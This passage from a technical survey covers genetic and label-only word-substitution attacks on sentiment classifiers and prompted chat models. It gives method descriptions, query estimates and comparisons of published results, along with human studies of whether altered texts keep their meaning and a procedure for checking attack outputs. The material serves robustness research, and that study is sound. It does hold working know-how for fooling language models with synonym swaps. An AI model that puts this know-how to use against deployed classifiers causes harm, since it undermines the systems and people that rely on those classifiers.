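| P: "horrific" and "muted" | 0.1 | positive | 0.88 |
| Q: "harsh" and "subdued" | 0.3 | positive | 0.87 |
| Child of P and Q: "horrific" and "subdued" | −0.4 | negative | 0.92 |

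The label flips at the fourth random substitution. Restoring "terrible" or "dull" would return the label to "negative", but the search can restore both "plot" and "good". Mutation then finds a closer synonym for each of the two words still changed, producing two candidates, P and Q, with one closer synonym each. Crossover can combine these synonyms, but the classifier labels the child "negative", so the search discards it. The final result is P, with 2 of 18 words changed.

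A text with "horrific", "subdued" and "great" would also have been positive, with a similarity of 0.90. The search can't reach this text because it works only on positions that still differ from the original after the second stage, and "good" is no longer one of them. The random start therefore affects the final text as well as whether the attack succeeds. *LimeAttack* (2023) makes this objection to all methods of this kind and instead builds its changes directly from the original text.

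### The 2020 results

Maheshwary and colleagues attacked 1,000 texts from each test set and rejected results with more than 25% of the words changed. They compared their attack with TextFooler, which uses the classifier's confidence scores.

| BERT on | Original accuracy | Accuracy left: TextFooler | Accuracy left: label-only | Words changed: TextFooler | Words changed: label-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
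| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 7.4% | 16.7% | 10.7% |
| IMDB | 90.0% | 13.6% | 1.1% | 6.1% | 3.1% |
| Yelp | 96.5% | 6.6% | 5.2% | 13.9% | 6.4% |

The label-only figures correspond to success rates of about 91%, 99% and 95%. Against an LSTM on IMDB, the attack succeeded on 99.8% of reviews and changed 2.9% of the words, compared with 97.0% and 14.7% for the 2018 genetic attack.

The attacks weren't compared under equal conditions. If they had been, it would be surprising for the attacker with less information to do better. The new attack chose from 50 neighbours per word, while the 2018 attack chose from 8 and kept at most 4. The new attack also keeps removing changes after the label flips, while TextFooler and the 2018 attack stop at the first success. That alone could explain much of the difference in the number of words changed.

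Maheshwary and colleagues also tested the stages separately. On IMDB against BERT, the random start left 20.1% of the words changed. Restoring original words reduced this to 6.0%, and adding the genetic search reduced it to 3.1%. On Yelp, the three figures were 24.3%, 9.7% and 6.7%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from restoring words, which doesn't require a population. Skipping that stage and running the genetic search immediately left 4.2% of the words changed on IMDB and made the search at least five times slower.

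The paper gives no query counts, but its settings allow an estimate. One mutation can take 51 queries, one for the original word and one for each of 50 synonyms, and the search may mutate each position up to 25 times. An average IMDB review has about 13 changed words when the genetic search begins, so mutation can use up to 13 × 25 × 51, or about 16,600 queries. Checking 29 children in each of 100 generations can add 2,900. Real searches should need fewer, because the part-of-speech filter shortens the synonym lists and a word restored to the original needs no further mutation. An attacker could also save queries by calculating similarity first and querying the classifier only for synonyms that increase it.

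### Searches without a population

Later researchers tried to reduce the number of queries, and most of them replaced the population with a single text. They usually call the 2020 attack HLBB, HLGA or HLA.

**TextHoaxer** (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) represents all the substitutions in a text as a matrix. Each row is the new word's vector minus the original word's. The attack adds random noise to the matrix, replaces each resulting vector with the nearest permitted synonym, and checks how the text's similarity to the original changed. It then moves the matrix in the direction that raised similarity. Penalties on row size discourage distant synonyms and unnecessary changes.

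**LeapAttack** also switches between words and continuous vectors. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) says that it repeatedly moves the text closer to the point where the label changes, uses random samples to estimate which direction improves the text, and looks for words in that direction.

**HQA-Attack** re-ranks the words to restore after each restoration, while the 2020 attack ranks them only once. For each word that has to stay changed, it tests five random synonyms and keeps the best one that preserves the flip. It then compares five neighbours of that synonym by similarity alone, without querying the classifier, to choose the direction in which to look for a better word.

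*HyGloadAttack* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) combines more than one optimization method with a matrix of this kind to avoid getting stuck in local optima.

**VIWHard**, a 2025 method, still uses a genetic algorithm. It first trains a model on the attacker's own computer to predict which words matter, then uses a masked language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. This leaves the genetic search fewer positions to consider. *Efficient text-based evolution algorithm to hard-label adversarial attacks on text* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) also keeps an evolutionary search.

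Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared four of the attacks on BERT, allowing up to 1,000 queries per text. The table shows the share of words changed.

| Attack | MR | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 genetic attack | 14.5% | 10.4% | 5.6% |
| TextHoaxer | 11.9% | 9.6% | 5.2% |
| LeapAttack | 14.6% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| HQA-Attack | 11.1% | 6.8% | 3.6% |

All four had the same success rate because they used the same random start, which determines whether the label flips. Success rate in these studies is therefore a poor measure of the search that follows, unless the researcher also limits how many words may change. The 2020 attack changed more words here than in its original test, which had no stated query limit.

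Ye and colleagues also ran score-based attacks from the same random start, using only the classifier's labels. On MR against BERT, TextFooler then changed 16.3% of the words and TextBugger 15.1%. The genetic search changed 14.5%, only slightly fewer than these two methods, which were designed to use scores.

A population-based search can do better by using past queries differently. *TextHacker* (2022) keeps a table of word importance learned from earlier queries and uses it to guide a local search. With a limit of 2,000 queries per text, it did better on most test sets than the 2018 genetic attack and particle swarm search, although both had access to the classifier's scores. But a full run of the 2018 attack takes about 5,000 queries, so the limit probably stopped many of its searches early.

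### Budgets of a few hundred queries

*LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested label-only attacks with even fewer queries. The smallest budgets were 50 queries for an MR sentence, 200 for a Yelp review and 400 for an IMDB review, including the queries for the random start. Their own attack, LBA, proposes a random synonym at one of the changed positions. It then decides whether to query the classifier based on the text's quality and how often changes at that position have flipped the label before. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to the same position later.

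Against BERT with the smallest query budgets, the 2020 genetic attack changed 31.0% of the words on MR, 34.2% on Yelp and 22.9% on IMDB. LBA changed 14.0%, 8.2% and 4.2%. The genetic attack changed more words because a single mutation can use more queries than the whole budget for an MR sentence.

Some of LBA's advantage may come from how Guo and colleagues measured it. They judged the attacks by similarity, share of changed words, grammatical errors and a language model's estimate of fluency, and LBA directly optimizes all four. They also report much worse results for the older attacks than Liu, Zhang and colleagues do. With 1,000 queries per IMDB review against BERT, the genetic attack changed 18.8% of the words in their tests and 5.6% in the earlier study, while HQA-Attack changed 10.1% and 3.6%. The studies may have used different versions of BERT or counted the queries for the random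 start differently.

Small query budgets also affect whether readers still agree with the original label. In Maheshwary and colleagues' study, people gave 96% of the altered IMDB reviews their original label. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label 50 texts per attack, made with 100 queries on MR and 700 on IMDB. The volunteers chose the original label 62.8% of the time on MR and 64.4% on IMDB for the genetic attack, compared with 70.4% and 90.6% for LBA. Random guessing between two labels would give about 50%, so many of the altered MR sentences no longer clearly expressed the original opinion.

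### Language models prompted to label sentiment

A developer can also classify a review by asking a language model whether it is positive or negative. The model often replies with one word, so the attacker has label-only access unless the service returns probabilities for the words in the answer. The model might reply "mixed" or refuse, and the attacker has to decide beforehand how to count those replies. Counting every unexpected reply as a flip would inflate the success rate.

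Language models can also give different answers to the same prompt, because they usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Guo and colleagues used a low temperature of 0.1 for two of their victim models, which makes the answers more consistent but doesn't guarantee that they will be the same each time.

This is a particular problem for a search that keeps only texts with the wrong label. Suppose a lightly altered review has a 10% chance of getting the wrong label on any one call, and a mutation tries 50 such reviews. If the answers are independent, the chance that at least one review gets the wrong label by luck is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5%. The search then favours the mislabelled texts most similar to the original, which are likely to include the least altered ones. Because the best text carries over without another query, one lucky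 answer can decide the result of the search.

An attacker can reduce this problem by repeating the query before accepting a new best text. If the attacker queries the classifier five more times and requires at least three wrong labels, a text that the classifier mislabels 10% of the time passes less than 1% of the time. Repeating every query in the search, rather than only these, would multiply the total number of queries by five or more. The attacker should also repeat the query for the original review, since a review that the classifier sometimes mislabels can appear to flip even when the substitutions have no effect.

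Each query to a large model also takes more computation than a query to BERT, partly because the model has to process the instructions along with the review. Maheshwary and colleagues found that few texts altered to fool one smaller classifier also fooled another. IMDB reviews altered to fool BERT lowered an LSTM's accuracy only from 89.8% to 86.9%. This suggests that an attacker would gain little by running the search on a small local model and sending only the finished text to the large one.

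### Word substitution against language models

Guo and colleagues used the smallest budgets, 50 queries on MR and 200 on Yelp, to attack three chat models. The success rates below are rounded, and the shares of changed words are for LBA.

| Victim | MR: success rate | MR: words changed | Yelp: success rate | Yelp: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 90% | 14.9% | 63% | 12.9% |
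| Vicuna, 7 billion parameters | 97% | 11.4% | 75% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 19.8% | 51% | 22.3% |

All the attacks again shared a random start, so the success rates measure how often replacing many words with random synonyms flips a model's answer. The altered texts for GPT-4o had about a fifth of their words replaced even after LBA's improvements, and the other attacks replaced about a third. Guo and colleagues didn't ask people to label these texts, but their volunteers often disagreed with the original label on MR sentences altered to fool BERT. In some of the flips here, the model may therefore have been right to change its answer.

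It is also unclear which OpenAI model they tested, because they call it a version of GPT-4o-mini-tts, and OpenAI uses "tts" for text-to-speech models.

Guo and colleagues left the genetic attack out of these tests because it had done poorly against smaller models. Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) included it in *PivotAttack* as one of seven methods they compared with their own under a limit of 100 queries. The models they attacked included Gemma 3 and the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They tested Qwen2.5 both zero-shot (with instructions but no training for the task) and fine-tuned (after further training on labelled examples).

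PivotAttack starts from the original text and searches for a small set of words that keeps the label the same when other words change. It leaves a candidate set unchanged, alters other words at random many times, and records how often the label stays the same. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it selects "great" and "character" and then replaces them. Averaging turns the labels into a graded score but takes many queries. With 25 queries, an observed share of 50% has a standard error of 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish between sets of nearly equal importance.

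Liang and colleagues report that PivotAttack flipped more labels with fewer queries than existing methods, including against fine-tuned models. The limit of 100 queries severely disadvantages the 2020 genetic attack, which can use them all on two mutations, so the comparison doesn't show how that attack would perform with a higher limit.

### A genetic search over attack methods

*OASIS* (Chen, Xiao and Liang, 2026) uses a genetic search to decide which attacks to run and in what order. Different attacks succeed on different texts, so running a second one after the first has failed can flip more labels. The search looks for a good chain of three methods from a pool of seven: HQA-Attack, VIWHard, TextHacker, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack, LimeAttack and SSPAttack. No method may appear twice, which leaves 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 chains.

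The search uses NSGA-II, the algorithm for several objectives that Mathai and colleagues applied to words. A member of the population is now a chain, and its two scores are its success rate and the average share of words it changes. Crossover keeps the first part of one parent and fills the remaining places from the other in order, skipping repeats. For example, if the parents are

HQA-Attack → VIWHard → TextHacker and LeapAttack → HQA-Attack → SSPAttack,

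and the cut falls after the first method, the child is HQA-Attack → LeapAttack → SSPAttack. Mutation either swaps two methods or replaces one with a method that the chain doesn't use.

Chen and colleagues ran this search on 100 MR sentences that BERT classified correctly, with 30 chains over 10 generations. From the chains that no other chain beat on both success rate and number of changes, they chose HQA-Attack → VIWHard → TextHacker as a compromise between the two. They used this chain on other test sets and classifiers without searching again. Each method starts from the original text, and the three share a budget of 1,000 queries. An altered text counts only if at most 10% of its words changed and its similarity to the original is at least 0.9.

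The table compares the chain's success rates with those of the best single method for each victim and test set.

| Victim | SST-2: chain | SST-2: best single | Yelp: chain | Yelp: best single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 52.3% | 36.5% | 85.2% | 81.4% |
| LSTM | 38.7% | 29.6% | 89.3% | 81.4% |
| DistilBERT | 44.8% | 43.8% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5, zero-shot | 48.7% | 47.2% | 40.1% | 38.3% |
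| Qwen2.5, fine-tuned | 42.0% | 37.5% | 64.2% | 61.3% |

The chain had the highest rate in every case, but its lead against DistilBERT and zero-shot Qwen2.5 was less than two percentage points. With 1,000 texts per test, a rate near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Chen and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the effect of random choices in the attacks. If the runs used the same texts, though, averaging them doesn't reduce the effect of which texts were chosen.

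The chain's advantage is clearer for an attacker who doesn't know which method suits the victim model. HQA-Attack was the best single method against fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on SST-2, where it flipped 37.5% of labels, but it flipped only 18.5% against the zero-shot version. VIWHard, which includes a genetic step, flipped 17.7% against the fine-tuned model and 45.4% against the zero-shot one. A chain that contains both methods did well against both models.

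There is less evidence that finding the chain requires a genetic search. When Chen and colleagues replaced NSGA-II with random search, the chain it found flipped 41.2% of labels for fine-tuned Qwen2.5 on SST-2, compared with 42.0% for NSGA-II. Joining the three best single methods gave 40.1%. The gap was much larger on Yahoo, a topic-classification test set, where NSGA-II reached 56.5% and random search 28.1%. But some of the Yahoo figures are hard to reconcile. The chain of the three best methods starts with HQA-Attack and reached 49.5%, although HQA-Attack alone reached 55.8%. With the full budget available to the first method, the chain should flip at least about as many labels as that method does alone.

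The space is also small enough to search completely. If every generation produces 30 children, NSGA-II evaluates up to 330 chains including the first population, more than the 210 that exist. Chen and colleagues regard testing all 210 as impractical because each test requires real attacks, but many of those attacks are repeats, since every method starts again from the original text. An attacker could run each of the seven methods once on the 100 sentences, record the results and the queries used, and use them to estimate how all 210 chains would perform. A genetic search would be more useful for longer chains or a larger pool, such as five methods out of twenty, which gives about 1.9 million chains.

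Some of the accepted texts are also poor English. One altered SST-2 sentence begins "coldly are now two signs that", where the original presumably had "there". It passed the similarity limit of 0.9 with only one word changed.

These studies provide results for genetic word search only on small open models. Chen and colleagues used a consumer graphics card, which suggests that their Qwen2.5 was a small version. VIWHard combines the genetic step with other techniques, so its success rate doesn't show what that step contributes. None of the studies tests a genetic word search on a current frontier model, or compares one with simpler searches on a large model with the thousands of queries available to the original attacks.

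## Checking that the altered text keeps its meaning

A genetic search stops when the classifier's label flips, but the attack succeeds only if the altered text keeps its meaning. In the worked example, the search replaced "dull" with "subdued". "The acting was subdued" is milder than "the acting was dull", and some readers would take it as neutral or even as praise. If so, the review has become more positive, and the new label may be correct.

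The search tends to produce substitutions that change a review's meaning because its fitness score rewards them. A classifier that labels 90% of reviews correctly has learned a good deal about how people express opinions, so the search can raise the probability of "positive" by making the review more positive as well as by exploiting a weakness in the classifier. Because the score doesn't distinguish between the two, a person has to read the altered review.

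Zang and colleagues print examples of the genetic attack changing a text's meaning and of it keeping the meaning. In one review, it changed "one of the worst films" to "one of the biggest films", which removes the complaint. In another text, it changed "happy" to "cheery" in a sentence that praises some actors' charisma. The sentence still praises the actors, so the label's flip to negative is a real error by the classifier.

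### Validity, similarity, grammar and naturalness

An altered text can fail in four ways, and each needs its own test.

| Property | Question | Usual measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Do readers still give the text its original label? | People label the text without seeing the original |
| Similarity | Does the text still mean the same? | People compare the two versions, or software compares sentence vectors |
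| Grammar | Did the substitutions add errors? | A grammar checker counts errors in both versions |
| Naturalness | Would a reader think a person wrote it? | People try to pick out altered texts from a mixture |

Replacing "pie" with "ham" changes a text's meaning but usually not its correct label. A substitution can also preserve the meaning but change the correct label, though this is rarer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, a 2020 study by Morris and colleagues, gives the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" when the classifier separates modern English from Early Modern English.

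The same study includes examples of the other failures, all produced by TextFooler. "A grates, lanky flick" is ungrammatical. "Gargantuan character interaction", which replaced "Great character interaction", is grammatical but unnatural. In a third example, a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and the classifier changed its label from positive to negative, as most readers probably would.

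When people judge whether an altered text keeps its meaning, the wording of the question affects their answers. Morris and colleagues ask whether the changes preserve the meaning. They advise against asking how "similar" the two texts are, because people may call two sentences similar when they differ by only a few words, even if those words reverse the meaning. To test naturalness, they show people a shuffled mix of real and altered texts. If people can't tell them apart with better than 50% accuracy, the alterations are undetectable.

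### Early user studies

Alzantot and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to label the sentiment of 100 altered reviews from their 2018 attack. The answers matched the original label 92.3% of the time. The volunteers also rated how similar each altered review was to its original, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), and the average was 2.23.

The first figure is hard to interpret because the study gives no rate for unaltered reviews. If volunteers had matched the labels of the originals 94% of the time, the substitutions would have had almost no effect on readers' judgments, whereas a rate of 100% would mean that they confused readers about one time in thirteen. The figure is also a share of answers rather than reviews. It could mean that one or two volunteers in 20 disagreed with the label of every review, or that nearly all of them disagreed with the labels of eight reviews and agreed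 with the rest.

Alzantot and colleagues describe the average difference of 2.23 as small, but the midpoint of the scale is 2.5. On average, the volunteers therefore placed the pairs about 40% of the way from "very similar" to "very different".

Mathai and colleagues showed 34 students and researchers pairs of original and altered texts from their multi-objective attack. Participants gave both texts the same label in 94% of cases and said the texts had the same meaning in 85%. They rated the altered texts 3.2 out of 5 for naturalness and the originals 3.5. The 94% figure is probably too high, because someone who has just labelled one version of a sentence is likely to give the other version the same label. The paper's abstract also presents this figure as the share of cases in which users couldn't distinguish the two texts, but people can give two texts the same label and still tell them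 apart.

### Agreement on unaltered texts

Zang and colleagues had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, label both original and altered SST-2 sentences as positive or negative. Three workers labelled each sentence, and the majority label was used. It matched the dataset's label for 90.0% of the original sentences, 65.5% of those that the genetic attack had altered to fool an LSTM, and 74.5% of those altered to fool BERT.

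Even on the original sentences, one label in ten didn't match, and the genetic attack increased disagreement by another 15 to 25 percentage points. The greedy attack with WordNet and the particle swarm attack with HowNet scored between 66.5% and 72.0%. The three attacks did not differ significantly from one another, but all scored significantly worse than the original sentences.

The workers also rated naturalness from 1 (machine generated) to 3 (human written). They gave the genetic attack's sentences about 2.2 and the originals only 2.30, so they weren't confident that the originals were human either. Without the originals' score for comparison, a reader might have concluded that the attack produced unnatural text.

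Validity was much lower than in the 2018 study partly because SST-2 texts are single sentences. The replaced word may have been the only one that expressed an opinion, whereas a long review has other sentences that still show what the reviewer thought.

### Looser rules and validity

Zang and colleagues then loosened the genetic attack's substitution rules. They considered 20 neighbours per word instead of 8, kept the best 10 instead of 4, and raised the distance limit from 0.5 to 1, which lowers the minimum cosine similarity from 0.875 to 0.5. The last column below is the success rate multiplied by the validity rate, which estimates the share of sentences where the attack changed the classifier's label but readers still chose the original one.

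| Victim on SST-2 | Rules | Success rate | Validity | Valid flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | original | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44% |
| LSTM | looser | 90.3% | 59.5% | 54% |
| BERT | original | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49% |
| BERT | looser | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47% |

Against BERT, the looser rules raised the success rate by 17 points without producing any more valid flips. Against the LSTM, they added about 9 points of valid flips and 13 points of invalid ones. Validity clearly fell for BERT, but the 6-point fall for the LSTM could be chance, since each rate comes from about 200 sentences and has a standard error of over 3 points.

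The number of valid flips can fall when the rules allow more texts, even though nearly all the texts allowed before are still available. This happens because the search stops at the first flip, and with looser rules it's more likely to reach one that changes the text's opinion before one that keeps it.

### Matching the rules to human judgement

Morris and colleagues tested how well two attacks met their stated goals. They used the genetic attack on an LSTM trained on IMDB and TextFooler on BERT with three sentiment test sets.

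People rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved the text's meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The genetic attack averaged 2.70 and TextFooler averaged 3.28. Morris and colleagues set the passing mark at 4 ("agree").

According to LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, 32% of the genetic attack's outputs and 50% of TextFooler's had more grammatical errors than the original texts. The errors included some that people rarely make, such as "can't compares".

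**Naturalness.** They tested only TextFooler's short MR sentences. People correctly identified texts as real or altered 69.2% of the time.

Morris and colleagues then looked for limits that would satisfy the readers. The average rating reached about 4 only when each new word had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the old one and the whole altered text had a sentence similarity of at least 0.98 with the original. TextFooler had accepted words with a cosine similarity as low as 0.5. They put the stricter limits and a grammar check into TextFooler and left its search method unchanged.

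| BERT on | Meaning rating: before | Meaning rating: after | Success rate: before | Success rate: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

People's accuracy at spotting altered MR sentences also fell, to 58.8%. The word-distance limit lowered the attack's success rate the most. Without it, the success rate on MR rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, compared with 28.7% without the sentence-similarity limit. Removing the grammar check while keeping the other two limits raised the rate only to 11.6%.

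Morris and colleagues conclude that BERT is relatively robust to synonym substitution when the attack has to preserve meaning and grammar, but their results support a weaker claim. A strict limit on word-vector similarity removes many good substitutions along with the bad ones, because word vectors match human judgements of similarity only roughly. The filters may therefore have rejected good altered versions of some sentences that the strict attack failed to flip. The passing mark is also based on meaning, and readers can still give a text the same label after it loses some of its meaning.

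Morris and colleagues also found that TextFooler had reported a higher success rate than the genetic attack because its rules were laxer. They ran both search methods on 1,000 MR sentences under the same rules. With TextFooler's rules, the genetic search flipped 95.0% of labels and TextFooler's own search flipped 91.1%. With the strict rules, the rates were 12.0% and 10.6%, and readers rated the two sets of texts almost equally. The genetic search's advantage was small, though, and it used about 42 times as many queries under TextFooler's rules and over 160 times as many under the strict ones.

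### People attacking a classifier by hand

A person who understands the text might preserve its meaning better than an automatic attack does. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 people on Mechanical Turk to attack RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, which the researchers had trained to 93.8% accuracy on IMDB. Participants could replace words but not add or delete them. After each change they saw the classifier's new confidence, and coloured highlighting showed which words most affected its prediction. The researchers instructed them to preserve the meaning and grammar.

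The participants submitted 170 altered reviews, of which 48.8% fooled the classifier. The researchers ran four automatic attacks on the same reviews, including the faster version of the genetic attack. A separate group of people then rated the sentiment of every text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). A text counted as keeping its sentiment if its average rating fell on the same side of 3 as the original label.

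| Attack | Success rate | Sentiment kept when the label flipped | Sentiment kept when it didn't | Queries per successful text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48.8% | 58% | 90% | 11 |
| Genetic | 38.2% | 86% | 98% | 3,558 |
| TextFooler | 99.4% | 93% | 100% (one text) | 515 |
| BAE | 43.0% | 82% | 97% | 293 |
| Particle swarm with HowNet | 100% | 82% | no such texts | 140,956 |

People were worse at keeping the sentiment than any of the algorithms, although they were explicitly told to keep it. They needed far fewer attempts than the algorithms, but the query counts cover only texts that kept their sentiment, and the count for people leaves out the queries needed to produce the highlighting.

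The two sentiment columns show the effect of selecting texts by the classifier's score. For the genetic attack, 98% of the texts that failed to flip the label kept their sentiment, compared with 86% of those that succeeded. The unsuccessful texts had about twice the share of words changed (14.0% against 6.9%), so the amount of change doesn't explain the difference. More likely, some labels flipped because the substitutions had changed the opinion the text expressed.

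One review in the study recommends a film as a cure for insomnia and calls it one of the dullest the reviewer has seen. The table shows how people rated four versions of the review.

| Version | Some of the changes | Classifier's label | Naturalness | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | negative | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| Genetic | "ever seen" → "always observed", "pop in" → "dad in" | negative | 1.5 | 1.8 |
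| TextFooler | "dullest" → "neatest" | positive | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Person | "dullest" → "simplest", "boggles" → "amazes" | positive | 4.3 | 1.4 |

The genetic attack changed 14 words and still didn't flip the label. It replaced "pop" with "dad", which is a synonym, but not in the phrase "pop in this movie". Readers found the result very unnatural but understood that the review was negative. TextFooler changed only one word, but it chose a near-opposite, which changed the meaning of the sentence. Readers still rated the review as very negative because the rest of it describes falling asleep. The altered review therefore passes a test of validity but would fail a strict test of similarity.

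This genetic example is worse than most, because an unsuccessful search keeps adding changes. Readers rated the successful genetic texts that kept their sentiment as slightly more natural, on average, than the originals. LanguageTool found added errors in 37.1% of all the genetic texts, close to the 32% that Morris and colleagues measured. It found added errors in 92.4% of BAE's texts.

A follow-up study by the same group, *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022), reports that the genetic attack's substitutes were typically about 4.5 times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced, compared with about 1.8 times for substitutes chosen by people. Rare words can sound odd to a reader, and the classifier was trained on fewer examples of them.

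The attack also removed words that express opinions. Of the words it replaced, 19.7% appeared in a standard list of words with positive or negative associations, but only 14.3% of the substitutes did. This drop may be partly because such lists omit rare words, but it is also consistent with some substitutions making the opinion milder.

### Human evaluations since 2023

*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) is the largest study of this question. It surveyed 378 people about texts from IMDB, Yelp and MR that had been altered by nine attacks on DistilBERT. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered texts in random order and never saw two versions of the same text in this part of the survey. The table gives the results for seven of the attacks.

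| Texts | Source of substitutes | Readers chose the original label |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | | 88.8% |
| Improved genetic, after Wang and colleagues | counter-fitted vectors | 87.5% |
| TextFooler | counter-fitted vectors | 85.9% |
| Faster genetic, after Jia and colleagues | counter-fitted vectors | 84.2% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT | 71.1% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% |
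| BAE | BERT | 55.4% |

Validity varied more with the source of the substitutes than with the search method. The two genetic attacks and the greedy TextFooler scored about the same, while the particle swarm attack, which also evolves a population, scored over 20 points lower. This partly conflicts with Zang and colleagues, who found no significant difference between HowNet and counter-fitted vectors. But the genetic attack they tested used the weaker language check from 2018, and all their texts were short.

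Across all nine attacks, readers chose the original label for 71.9% of altered texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that the attacks changed how people understood the other 28.1%. But readers also disagreed with the labels of 11.2% of unaltered texts, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement.

The results for the two genetic attacks weren't significantly different from those for unaltered text, but this doesn't prove that the attacks preserved meaning. Each attack received about 210 labels, which gives a standard error of about 2.5 points. The faster genetic attack's deficit of 4.6 points could therefore be due to chance, but it is large enough that it may be real. Participants also suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered texts, and they picked out about half of the changed words, so the texts may look wrong even when they keep their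 label.

Other recent results vary widely with the task and the attack. *SSCAE* (2024) describes an attack that uses a language model to choose substitutes, and reports that readers were 6.5 points less accurate on its altered Yelp reviews than on the originals.

The lowest figures come from fact-checking and misinformation data. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that human judges found the meaning preserved in only 11% of its altered texts, although automatic scores had been much higher. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), judges said that 7% of the texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% made no sense. That attack deletes words as well as replacing them, and takes its replacements from a masked language model. These judges also applied a stricter standard, because a new date or place changes a factual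 claim but rarely changes the opinion in a review. The figures therefore don't estimate validity for sentiment attacks, but they show how far automatic similarity scores can differ from human judgement.

Some researchers now use language models as judges. In *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023), both people and GPT-4 rated the paper's altered texts higher than those from earlier attacks. A model can rate thousands of texts cheaply, but it may be fooled by some of the same substitutions as the classifier under attack. Researchers should first compare its ratings with people's on a sample of altered texts.

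### When unnatural wording is acceptable

How much these failures matter depends on the attack's purpose. Dyrmishi and colleagues assume an attacker who must deceive people as well as software. A phishing email with strange wording may pass the spam filter, but its recipient will be suspicious.

A developer looking for weaknesses doesn't have to deceive anyone. If a classifier labels "horrific acting" as positive, it has made a mistake, however awkward the rest of the sentence is. Even the unaltered IMDB reviews that Mozes and colleagues used had an average of 10.8 errors each, according to LanguageTool, so a classifier for such reviews has to cope with poor grammar. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) similarly accepts misspelled words and broken syntax, but only when the aim is to make the model more robust. Morris and colleagues also say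 that some uses need fewer or looser constraints.

This argument applies to naturalness and grammar, and to some extent to similarity, but not to validity. If readers think the opinion has changed, the classifier hasn't made an error, and a developer who trains it to keep the old label would teach it something false. Failures on very strange texts are also weak evidence of how often the classifier will fail in ordinary use, even when the failures are real.

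### A procedure for checking results

A researcher can check an attack's output with a fairly small survey.

1. **Draw a random sample of the successful texts.** Choosing the best examples by hand would bias the result. If validity is near 80%, a sample of 50 texts gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, 100 texts give 8, and 250 give 5. Adding raters makes the label of each text more reliable but doesn't replace adding texts.

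2. **Include unaltered reviews.** About 200 altered and 200 unaltered texts are enough to detect a fall in agreement from 90% to 80% in four studies out of five. Detecting a fall to 85% takes nearly 700 of each. It's also useful to include some texts from failed searches. If these keep their label much more often than the successful ones, the search is probably changing opinions.

3. **Keep the raters blind.** They shouldn't know which texts are altered, what the classifier predicted or what the original label was, and no rater should see both versions of a review at this stage. At least three people should label each text. An "unclear" option reduces the number of guesses.

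4. **Test the other properties afterwards.** Once the labels are in, raters can see the two versions together and say whether the changes preserve the meaning. A grammar checker should run on both versions, so that the count includes only errors that the attack added. If naturalness matters, different raters can try to pick out the altered texts from a mixture.

5. **Count only valid flips as successes.** Suppose an attack flips 800 of 1,000 correctly classified reviews, and raters keep the original label for 150 of 200 sampled flips. Validity is 75%, so the valid success rate is 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The researcher should report this next to the raw rate of 80%.

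The 60% is slightly too low if raters also dispute the labels of some unaltered reviews. If they agree with 90% of those labels, a rough correction gives 0.80 × 0.75 ÷ 0.90, or about 67%. This assumes that raters make mistakes as often on altered reviews that kept their opinion as on unaltered ones. A cleaner method is to have a separate group label the original reviews first and to attack only the reviews whose labels they confirm.

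If validity is low, the researcher should tighten the substitution rules and run the search again, rather than just delete the invalid texts from the results. The search stopped when it found those texts, so it may have missed valid alterations of the same reviews that also fool the classifier.

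## Testing and training classifiers to withstand word substitution

A developer can run a genetic attack on a classifier and count how many texts it still labels correctly. This count is an upper bound on the number of texts that are safe from word substitution, because the search can fail even when a substitution that would flip the label exists.

### Upper estimates and lower bounds

Robust accuracy is the share of texts that a classifier still labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Long reviews have too many permitted alterations for anyone to measure it directly, and accuracy under attack gives only an upper bound.

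A certificate is a proof that no permitted alteration changes the label of a particular text. Certified accuracy is the share of texts that have both the correct label and such a proof. It is a lower bound, because a classifier can be robust on a text without anyone being able to prove it. For the same texts and substitution sets,

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

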